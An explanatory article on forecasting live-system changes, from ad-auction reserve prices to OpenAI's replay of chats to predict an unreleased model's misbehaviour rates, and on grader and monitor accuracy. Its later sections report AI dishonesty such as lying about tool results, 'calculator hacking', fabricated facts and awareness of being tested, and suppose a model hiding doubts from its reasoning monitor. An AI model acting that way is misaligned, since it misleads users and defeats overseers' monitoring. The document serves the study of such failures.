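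Advertisers in search auctions pay the next-highest bid, but when a page has several positions, a higher reserve can change what they bid. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks a day, the lower one gets 70, and the reserve is $0.10. The lower advertiser values a click at $1 and pays the reserve, so its daily profit is 70 × $0.90 = $63. It would make the same profit in the top position at a price of $0.37 per click. In a standard model of these auctions, it therefore bids $0.37, which is what the advertiser above it pays. If the reserve rises to $0.20, its profit in the lower position falls to $56, and the same calculation gives a bid of $0.44.

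Daily revenue was $7 + $37 = $44. Replay with fixed bids predicts $14 + $37 = $51, but revenue in the new equilibrium is $14 + $44 = $58, so it predicts only half of the gain. In this model, each advertiser on the page pays the same extra amount, so with six advertisers, replay with fixed bids would predict only a sixth of the gain. Edelman and Schwarz (2010) show in *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions* that most of the extra revenue from the best reserve comes from these indirect effects.

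The response can also go the other way. If a seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's reserves, advertisers have a reason to bid less today, and *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) warns that this may reduce the seller's revenue. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a static replay's forecast will be too high or too low.

### What happened when sellers changed their prices

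*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes an experiment on 461,648 search terms at Yahoo, where the reserve price had been 10 cents per click. The team used past bids and a model of equilibrium bidding to estimate what clicks were worth to advertisers, then calculated the best reserve for each term. The median of these reserves was 20 cents. In 2008 Yahoo moved the reserve roughly halfway to the calculated value for 95% of the terms and left it unchanged for the rest.

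The paper also simulates revenue for an illustrative term with a best reserve of 37 cents. Moving the reserve halfway to that level would raise revenue by about 45% with two advertisers, 12% with six and 4% with ten. In the experiment, revenue rose by 2.7% overall, by about 10% on terms with few advertisers and by about 2.5% on terms with many. These are the working paper's estimates, and the published ones differ. The sizes aren't directly comparable because the illustrative term calls for a larger change than most, but the experiment matched the model's prediction that reserves matter more when there are fewer bidders.

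The calculation was wrong about some groups of search terms. On terms with a best reserve below 20 cents, revenue fell by 9.2%. One possible reason is that Yahoo gave advertisers with popular ads a discount on the reserve, so some of them could pay less than the old 10 cents. The calculation left out this discount. If that is the reason, the error came from reproducing the auction inaccurately rather than from the theory of bidding. Revenue also fell by 2.2% on terms with fewer than ten searches a day. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that advertisers may not spend much time adjusting their bids on such terms.

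Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, ran 12 experiments with a large publisher that had no reserve prices. They calculated reserve prices on the assumption that advertisers would not change their bids, and revenue rose by 32% compared with similar slots that still had no reserve. But advertisers raised their bids by an average of 6 cents per thousand views. They won about as many slots as before and paid more for them. Choi and Mela think some advertisers aim for a minimum number of views, and therefore bid more when slots become harder to win. The bid data cover only advertisers who agreed to share them, who accounted for about 16% of revenue.

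Because of this response, the best reserves were higher than those the team had used. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, estimates that accounting for the minimum number of views adds nine percentage points to the revenue gain. In a final experiment, revenue tended to be highest near the improved model's recommended reserves.

A change of auction format gives bidders much more to adjust to. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, studied publishers on the ad exchange Xandr that switched from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2020. A static replay of this change would charge every winner its full logged bid. According to the July 2026 version of the paper, prices jumped by 25% to 70% relative to publishers that had not switched. After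 the three later switches, the increase tended to fade over 30 to 60 days, in some estimates completely, although the pattern depends on the statistical method. A replay's price forecast could therefore look accurate in the first week but be far too high two months later.

In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers using the exchange's own bidding algorithm than for those using other algorithms, which suggests that the exchange's algorithm adapted better by shading bids more. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) describes bid-shading software and estimates that prices would roughly double without it. As more advertisers use software that learns from recent prices, forecasts based on fixed bids will probably go out of date sooner.

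### Small changes near an equilibrium

Bottou and colleagues propose a way to include advertisers' responses when a change is small. They assume each advertiser already makes the bid that maximizes its profit and will do so again after the change.

This assumption makes it possible to estimate what a click is worth to an advertiser. Suppose a slightly higher bid would bring the advertiser 5 more clicks a day and raise its daily cost by $10, or $2 per extra click. The advertiser would already be bidding higher if a click were worth more than that, and lower if it were worth less, so the value must be about $2.

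To measure these effects, the platform needs random variation in bids, but advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. Bing ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate, so it can randomly vary the predicted click rate instead, which has the same effect on the order of the ads.

Once the platform has estimated the value of a click to each advertiser, it can calculate how all the best bids would shift together after a small change. The effect on revenue is then the

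effect with bids fixed + the sum over advertisers of (change in bid × effect of that bid on revenue).

Suppose raising the reserve by 1% would add 0.5% to revenue if bids stayed fixed, but would lead advertisers to cut their bids by 0.4%. If each 1% cut in bids lowers revenue by 0.8%, the net gain is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18%.

These effects are slopes measured at the current bids, and they may be quite different after a large change. The calculation also leaves out advertisers who don't bid now but might start. Some advertisers bid so high that a small change in their bid affects neither their clicks nor their costs, so the platform can't work out what a click is worth to them. Others may find that no bid gives them a satisfactory return, and the equations don't show what they would do then. A platform could still make a large change in small steps, waiting for bids to settle and measuring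 the slopes again after each one.

Another option is to choose a goal that depends less on advertisers' reactions. In one tuning exercise at Bing, Bottou and colleagues maximised the estimated value that advertisers got from clicks, with a limit on the number of ads above the search results. Raising prices alone doesn't increase this value, so tuning for it is less likely to select settings that would drive advertisers away.

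### How far could bids fall?

A seller that can't predict the response can still calculate how large a response would cancel the forecast gain. If replay forecasts a revenue lift of L, the gain disappears when the response reduces the replayed revenue by L / (1 + L). For the 47.7% lift that Shekhar and Howard found on iPinYou's log, that reduction is 0.477 / 1.477 = 32%. A lift of 1% disappears if revenue falls by just under 1%.

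How far bids must fall to do this depends on how far the winning bids are above the new reserve. Suppose ten slots sell for 80 each, and the seller raises the reserve to 100. If every winning bid is above 100 and every other bid is below it, replayed revenue rises from 800 to 1,000, a gain of 25%. The seller could then lose two of the ten sales and still earn 800.

If the winning bids are 110, 120 and so on up to 200, the gain disappears when all bids fall by about 17% and becomes a loss when they fall by more than 23%. If every winning bid is 104, a 5% fall leaves all ten slots unsold. The replayed gain is the same in both cases, so a seller should also report the fall in bids that would erase it.

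### Tests in which both groups share a budget

Shared budgets can also distort an ordinary A/B test. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) gives the example of an advertiser that pays $20 per view and already spends its whole $100 budget. A better algorithm for choosing which users see the ad can't increase the advertiser's spending. But if only half of the users get the new algorithm, the advertiser might buy three views from them and two from the other half. The test would then show revenue of $60 against $40, a 50% gain, even though revenue after a full launch would still be $100. At LinkedIn, where Liu and colleagues worked, ignoring this problem typically led to "one to two times overestimation of the treatment effect".

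Interference can occur without budgets. *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (2018) points out that raising one bidder's reserve reduces the competition that other bidders face, even if their own reserves stay the same.

In an ordinary A/B test, as in Bing's experiment with randomised reserves, advertisers also have little chance to respond to the prices in just one group. A replay with fixed bids can therefore closely match an A/B test while both wrongly predict the results of a full launch.

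Yahoo assigned whole search terms to the new or old reserves, so everyone bidding on a term faced the same rule and could respond to it. But some advertisers priced out of the 95% of terms with new reserves could have moved their spending to the 5% with old ones, which would make the measured gain too small.

A *budget-split* test creates two separate markets by dividing users at random into two groups and dividing each campaign's budget in the same proportion. The platform runs the old policy in one market and the new policy in the other, and tracks spending separately. In the $100 example, each market has $50 to spend, so the new algorithm can't use up the old one's budget. The method assumes that a campaign with half the users and half the budget behaves like the original, which becomes doubtful when budgets are very small. It also leaves little room for other tests, because each one needs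 a further split. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) therefore proposes dividing the market into segments and running a separate budget-split test in each.

A *switchback* test alternates the whole market between the two policies, so they never draw on the same budgets at the same time. Shekhar and Howard recommend it for their winning rule. But one period can still affect the next. In the example with campaigns A and B, if a test used the new reserve in the morning and the old one in the afternoon, A's running out of money would be wrongly attributed to the old reserve. Each period would have to last at least a full day, so that it starts with fresh budgets.

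Longer periods mean fewer comparisons and noisier results. Liu and colleagues considered effects that a budget-split test would detect 80% of the time in two online marketplaces. A switchback test would have detected them only 5.1% and 5.2% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected when there is no effect. A test that assigned whole campaigns to the old or new policy would have detected them 5.2% and 12% of the time. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that such tests are noisy because budgets range from under $100 to over $1 million.

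A budget-split test can measure how the platform's pacing software responds, because the software gets separate data from each market. But an advertiser who sets one bid for a campaign sets it for both markets, so they can't respond to the new policy separately. A switchback test lets advertisers respond, but only if each period is long enough. If they need 60 days to adjust, as some did at Xandr, a year has room for only six periods. In that case, it may be better to keep some publishers or search terms on the new policy for several months and compare them with others on the old one.

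## Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A developer who replays chats instead of auctions has no bids or budgets to predict, but has to judge whether each new answer is acceptable. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses graders for this. The method grew out of a December 2025 post on "production evaluations" by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, and uses slightly refined versions of that post's categories of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools.

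Williams and colleagues call the candidate model X and the earlier model whose traffic they sample Y. X → Y means that X answers prefixes from Y's traffic. For a misbehaviour c, the rate in the replay, r_c(X → Y), serves as the forecast of r_c(X), the rate once people use X. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, for example, they ran GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2.

### The procedure

1. **Sample prefixes.** The team picks user messages at random from Y's recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that point. A chat with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a given prefix as a chat with one, so the results are rates per answer, not per chat or per user.
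2. **Generate answers.** X writes the next answer to each prefix, in an environment as close to production as the team can make it.
3. **Look for new problems.** An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the team doesn't yet track.
4. **Fix the graders.** The team adds any new problems to its list, writes grading instructions for each one and then freezes them.
5. **Record a forecast.** If a grader flags K of N answers, the forecast is (K + ½) / (N + 1). With no flags in 200,000 answers, this gives 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero.
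6. **Measure again after release.** The team applies the same graders to X's real traffic and repeats the audit. For GPT-5.4, it used traffic from 7 to 21 days after release.

The GPT-5.4 study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The graders, copies of an older model called GPT-5 Thinking, judged only the final answer.

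The audit is necessary because a grader detects only the behaviours its instructions describe. GPT-5.1 introduced *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In a later test, the audit found this behaviour in simulated traffic, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release.

OpenAI also uses models to find unknown problems in real chats. The models flag places where a user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group similar cases. This method can't work on a simulated answer, because no user has replied to it.

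### How it differs from replaying an auction

Williams and colleagues cite Bottou and colleagues as a precedent for treating a change to a live system as a counterfactual question. The table compares deployment simulation with auction replay.

| | Auction replay | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the log | Requests and bids | Conversation up to a user's message |
| Produced by the replay | Winning ads and prices | The next answer |
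| Outcome to measure | Often a click, which a newly chosen ad never had a chance to get | Misbehaviour in the answer, which a grader can inspect |
| Still unknown | Clicks, and how bidders would respond | Future prefixes, the state of tools, and the user's next message |

Deployment simulation discards the old model's answers and generates new ones with the unreleased model, so it needs no propensities. The grader can assess a new answer even if the old model would never have written it.

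Results from replayed conversations are also easier to check than those from ad auctions, where nobody can check a predicted click on an ad that never appeared. A person can read the answer that a grader judged and overrule the grader.

But we can't tell from the log which prefixes people will write once X is available. The support problem that arises with ads also applies to prefixes. If X has a new tool, there may be no logged chats in which anyone tries to use it, and reweighting can't create them.

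A model may answer the same prefix differently each time, unlike an auction replayed under a fixed rule, which always gives the same price. When the number of answers is fixed, generating one answer for each of many prefixes is generally the best way to estimate an overall rate, because a second answer to the same prefix usually adds less information than an answer to a new one.

### When most of the flags are false

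Let θ be the true misbehaviour rate, s the share of real cases that the grader flags, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a paper from Pinterest, give the measured rate as

s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Suppose a grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. The table shows its results for three behaviours, with rates per 100,000 answers.

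| True rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Rise in measured rate if the true rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 98 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% | 8% |

For the rarest behaviour, a model that misbehaved twice as often would look only slightly worse. Measuring again after release with the same grader would test the replay but wouldn't reveal this problem. The grader would flag about 109 answers per 100,000 both times, so the forecast would look perfect even though most of the flags were wrong.

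Some of OpenAI's graders must be much more accurate than this one. After GPT-5.4's release, the self-harm grader flagged 3.7 answers per 100,000. That figure includes false flags, so the grader's false-positive rate can't have been much higher. We can't infer much this way about the grader for fabricated facts, because it flagged 322 per 100,000.

If the team can estimate s and f from answers that people have labelled, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

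θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language models used as graders. In the last row of the table, the estimator corrects the measured 109 per 100,000 back to 10. But if the team estimated f as 95 per 100,000 instead of 100, the corrected rate would be about 16, and if they estimated it as 105, the rate would be about 4. Estimating f to within 5 per 100,000 would take about 1.5 million answers that people had confirmed as acceptable.

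Having people read the flagged answers takes much less work. A sample of 700,000 answers would contain about 760 flagged ones, and removing the ones flagged by mistake would leave 9 per 100,000, close to the true rate of 10.

This doesn't recover the cases the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one part of the data. No correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero, because either a very good system or a very poor grader can produce that count.

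Graders can also apply the wrong standard. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5* gives an example from a test that doesn't use representative traffic. The score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

A grader may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, which can bias a comparison between them. Suppose two models both misbehave 10 times per 100,000, but the new one's style raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The measured rate rises from 109 to 129 per 100,000, so the new model looks 18% worse.

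*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader can be much better at judging one model's exam answers than another's. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3. Using the same correction for both models in biology produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A team that wants to correct its rates therefore needs labelled answers from the new model as well as the old one.

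A grader could also favour models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) raised this concern in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, which used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies. Replacing the grader with OpenAI's o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. But both graders came from OpenAI, so they could share a bias.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

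For the misalignment categories, OpenAI's graders also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Some categories depend on this reasoning. For example, an answer counts as containing fabricated facts only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't, and a grader that sees only the answer may be unable to tell this from a mistake.

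According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning flagged about 2.1% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking. About 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of real cases. If those figures hold at a flagged rate of 2.1%, false flags and missed cases nearly cancel, and the true rate is about 2.0% (2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84). But the monitor would also wrongly flag about 0.4% of honest answers. For a behaviour that occurs in only 10 of every 100,000 answers, the same error rates would produce about 400 false flags and 8 correct ones.

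Williams and colleagues tested how much the reasoning matters by hiding it from the graders. They replayed chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and compared the results with real use. The forecasts for misalignment were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders saw the reasoning and 3.1 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll included more models and found factors of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Hiding the reasoning had the largest effect on forecasts for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

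These tests show what happens when a grader can't see the reasoning, but not when the reasoning is misleading. If a future model stopped writing down its doubts but still hid them from users, the measured rate of concealed uncertainty would fall both in the replay and after release, so the forecast would look accurate and the model would appear to have improved.

### What a sample can rule out

Even with a perfect grader, a sample can miss rare behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in N answers is about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so a sample with no cases gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/N. For 200,000 answers, the limit is about 1.5 per 100,000.

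Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, even a misbehaviour rate of 1.5 per 100,000 messages would mean about 37,500 cases a day.

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Somewhat more common behaviours are also hard to measure precisely. Ten cases in 200,000 answers suggest a rate of 5 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 9.2.

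Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that it would contain no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. They derived the rate as follows:

1. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and accepted a total risk of 5% that any kind above the threshold would appear too rarely to be found. That allows a risk of 0.5% for each kind.
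3. The number of times a rare behaviour appears in a large sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution. For the chance of nine or fewer cases to be 0.5%, the average must be 20.
4. The sample had about 700,000 answers, so the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

The first assumption means that the audit finds every kind with 10 or more cases. The main evidence for it is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common. If the audit instead detected only one case in five and needed ten detected cases to identify a new kind, the sample would have to contain 100 cases on average, and the threshold would rise to about 14 per 100,000.

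The threshold also applies to the audit after release. The prefixes for the forecast came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sample, which had only about 200,000 conversations. With one answer per conversation, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000 for an audit before release, even with perfect recall.

### Estimating rarer failures

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million answers, a developer would need to sample about 30 million answers. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from prefixes that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues do the same with posts on Pinterest. The team sets each post's chance of selection using a risk score from existing safety models, then corrects by inverse propensity weighting. OpenAI has also announced LASER, a tool that uses classifiers and reasoning models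 to find the most useful data for safety tests.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of prefixes as risky, and the model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 of those and never on the others. The overall rate is 1 in a million, so a random sample of 200,000 would probably contain no cases. If half of the sample came from the risky 1%, it would contain about ten cases, and weighting the rate in that half by 1% gives an overall rate of 0.01 × 10 / 100,000, or 1 in a million.

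But the team wouldn't know that the other prefixes were safe. Even if the other 100,000 answers contained no cases, the upper limit for the remaining 99% of traffic would be about 3 per 100,000, 30 times the estimate. Risk-weighted sampling is therefore much better at measuring the failures that the classifier predicts than at ruling out others.

Another approach is to study one prompt at a time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

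To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, the team alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. The team then generates answers with this unsafe version and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, as in inverse propensity weighting.

If the original model would write a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version would write it once in 10, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version writes it about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In the paper's experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

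Reweighting can work here, even for long answers, because the team can calculate both probabilities exactly and keeps the two versions similar, for instance by letting the unsafe version write only the first few words. But the unsafe version must be reasonably likely to fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original gives, most samples will contain none, and the estimate will usually be too low.

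A related method has the same weakness. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe variant and extrapolate the failure rate back to the original model. A commenter on the post imagined a model that occasionally calls users "buffoon" and a variant that tends to say "numbskull" instead. Adding more of the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation misses "buffoon".

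Liu and colleagues avoid using a second model. Their method starts many answers to one prompt and pauses them at intervals. It copies the partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look dangerous and together represent 2% of the probability. If the method replaces them with 50 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.04%. If 5 of the copies end in a failure and no other answers do, the estimate is 0.2%. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if the method is bad at spotting dangerous beginnings, though the estimate is then noisier.

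Both this method and the one from Angell and colleagues give the risk for a single prompt, but a release forecast needs the average over all the prompts people write. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster can't learn much about the rest from a few prompts.

*Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. It estimates each prompt's chance of causing a failure and measures how the highest chances grow as more prompts are included. The growth follows a power law in the logarithm of the probability, which the paper extends to the number of prompts expected in real use. The motivating example in Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* is a trick for getting around a model's safeguards that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a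 million in real use.

The extrapolation assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Williams and colleagues warn that neither risk-weighted sampling nor its corrections will be enough if a new capability causes failures that old prefixes don't trigger.

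## How forecasts for the GPT-5 series compared with real use

Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 was the starting point, so they made forecasts for the other three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each model, which gave 60 forecasts to compare with measured rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

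To check whether its forecasts were useful, the team compared them with two simpler baselines. The *no-change baseline* assumes that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the last one. For the other baseline, OpenAI tests each new model on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

Models fail far more often on these prompts than in real use. GPT-5.2 failed on 19% of the harassment prompts, but graders found harassment in 0.056% of its real answers. To convert one rate into the other, the team plotted both for the three earlier models on logarithmic scales and fitted a separate straight line for each of nine kinds of disallowed content. The baseline doesn't cover the other 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

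### Two rounds of forecasts

The team publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. The paper describes this as before the model's release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5. The paper also says that measurement began on March 12, seven days after release, which again implies a March 5 release. Either way, the team registered the forecasts before the conversations it used to check them took place.

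After GPT-5.4's release, the team made the simulation more realistic and ran it again. It registered the new forecasts on April 20, with the same categories, measurement period and statistical tests, before first looking at the real rates on April 21. But GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks by then, so the new forecasts couldn't have informed the decision to release it.

Once it had seen the outcomes, the team found a mistake in each baseline. Correcting them made both baselines harder to beat.

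### Six of the forecasts

The table compares six of the April forecasts with real use, in rates per 100,000 answers. An error of 2× means a forecast was either twice the measured rate or half of it.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
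| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2× | 4.7× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, became three times as common in GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The simulation predicted large falls in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but both became more common. Over all 20 categories, the median error was about 1.5× both for the simulation and for assuming no change.

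### Will a behaviour become more common?

A developer may only want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. To predict this, the team compared the new model's replayed rate with the old model's. The table covers the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods can forecast, across three model changes.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
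|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5× | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| **All** | **20 of 27** | **16 of 27** |

The simulation forecast large changes much better than small ones, for which it did little better than guessing. Across all categories, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, it forecast 84% of the large changes correctly.

The best-known result is that the simulation correctly forecast 12 of 13 large changes, usually given as 92%. A summary that Williams and colleagues posted online attributes this result to the GPT-5.4 study, but nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases, while forecasts from the difficult prompts were right in two. The key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* state that the simulation correctly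 predicted error trends 92% of the time, without mentioning that the figure covers only large changes.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses are ties in the extremism category. None of the models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so that test could not show a change, and the team counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 of 10 large changes right, against 7 for the difficult prompts, and 17 of 24 changes overall, against 16. Being unable to show a change is a real weakness of the difficult prompts, and the simulation got all three extremism changes right. But some of those changes rest on very few cases. GPT-5.1's measured rate of 2.0 per 100,000, for instance, amounts to about four flagged answers in 200,000.

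### How much does a correlation of 0.91 show?

Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between the forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this correlation reflects stable differences between kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's measured rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, and a behaviour that is common in one model is usually common in the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a no-change baseline that copied GPT-5.2's rates.

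Dividing each rate by GPT-5.2's rate removes the stable differences and leaves only the changes. The correlation between forecast and real changes is about 0.4 over all 20 categories, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking, the one category with a very large forecast error. The simulation therefore contained information about what would change. These correlations may be somewhat too high, because both changes are calculated from the same GPT-5.2 measurement, and a chance error in it would shift them in the same direction.

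### Two scoring rules

Williams and colleagues mostly report errors as factors, as in the table of six forecasts, because they care most about errors large enough to change how much harm a developer expects. For their statistical tests, they use the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct. Let r be the measured rate and p the forecast, both per 100,000. A wrong forecast then scores worse than a perfect one by about

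r × ln(r / p) − (r − p)

points per 100,000 answers.

The two rules can disagree because the second, log-likelihood, gives much more weight to common behaviours. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.3 for extremism, and the measured rate was 4.6. That is an error of 3.5×, with a penalty of 2.5 points. For lying about tools, the forecast that assumed no change was 65.0, and the measured rate was 206.8. That error is slightly smaller, at 3.2×, but the penalty is 98 points. This weighting makes statistical sense, since hundreds of cases are stronger evidence against a forecast than a handful. But a rare behaviour can matter more to a developer than a common one, and neither rule accounts for how much harm each behaviour does.

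The log-likelihood rule also penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If the measured rate is 100, it deducts 31 points for a forecast of 200 but only 19 for a forecast of 50. In a safety forecast, though, underestimating is usually the more dangerous mistake.

### Simulation against no change

The team had predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change baseline on the log-likelihood rule, but it did not. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories but finished 65 points behind in total. Relative to the baseline, it gained 97 points on lying about tools but lost 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking. The differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out.

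To allow for chance, the team used a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference could as easily have gone the other way. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the total favours the simulation at least as much as the observed total does. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the result does not support the claim that simulation is better. It is also only weak evidence that simulation is worse, because it depends so much on three categories. Measured as a factor, the simulation's geometric mean error was slightly smaller, at 1.75× against 1.80×.

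The comparison is fragile enough that correcting one of the mistakes reversed its result. The registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation appeared to be 156 points ahead of the no-change baseline until that number was corrected, which put it 65 points behind.

The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This grouping favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will be in that group.

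Williams and colleagues attribute the poor results for stable categories partly to a fixed bias in the simulation. For example, replaying GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6, while its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5, about 3% lower than GPT-5.2's. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the measured 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. This adjustment works when the bias is the same for both models, but across all nine kinds of disallowed content it improves four forecasts, makes four worse and leaves one unchanged.

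### Simulation against difficult prompts

The simulation finished 55 points ahead of the difficult prompts and did better in six of nine categories. Only 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations were at least as favourable, which gives p = 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Williams and colleagues had already seen the outcomes when they corrected this baseline, so they say the result should not count as *confirmatory*, a term for tests whose every step was fixed in advance.

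The table shows how the results changed between rounds. A lower p-value is stronger evidence that the simulation beats the baseline.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Registered April 20 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April forecasts, with corrected baselines | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The first row is closest to what a developer would have at release, and its forecasts did not reliably beat either baseline.

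The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline. Each conversion line was based on only three earlier models, and the method forecast poorly when a model made no mistakes on the prompts. GPT-5.4 passed all the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the baseline forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 real answers, but the measured rate was 11.4. For extremism, it forecast 0.1 and the measured rate was 4.6. Assuming no change would have beaten the difficult prompts by 52 points in these nine categories, almost as much as the simulation did.

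The difficult prompts are still useful, because OpenAI designed them to show how a model handles hard cases, not to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.
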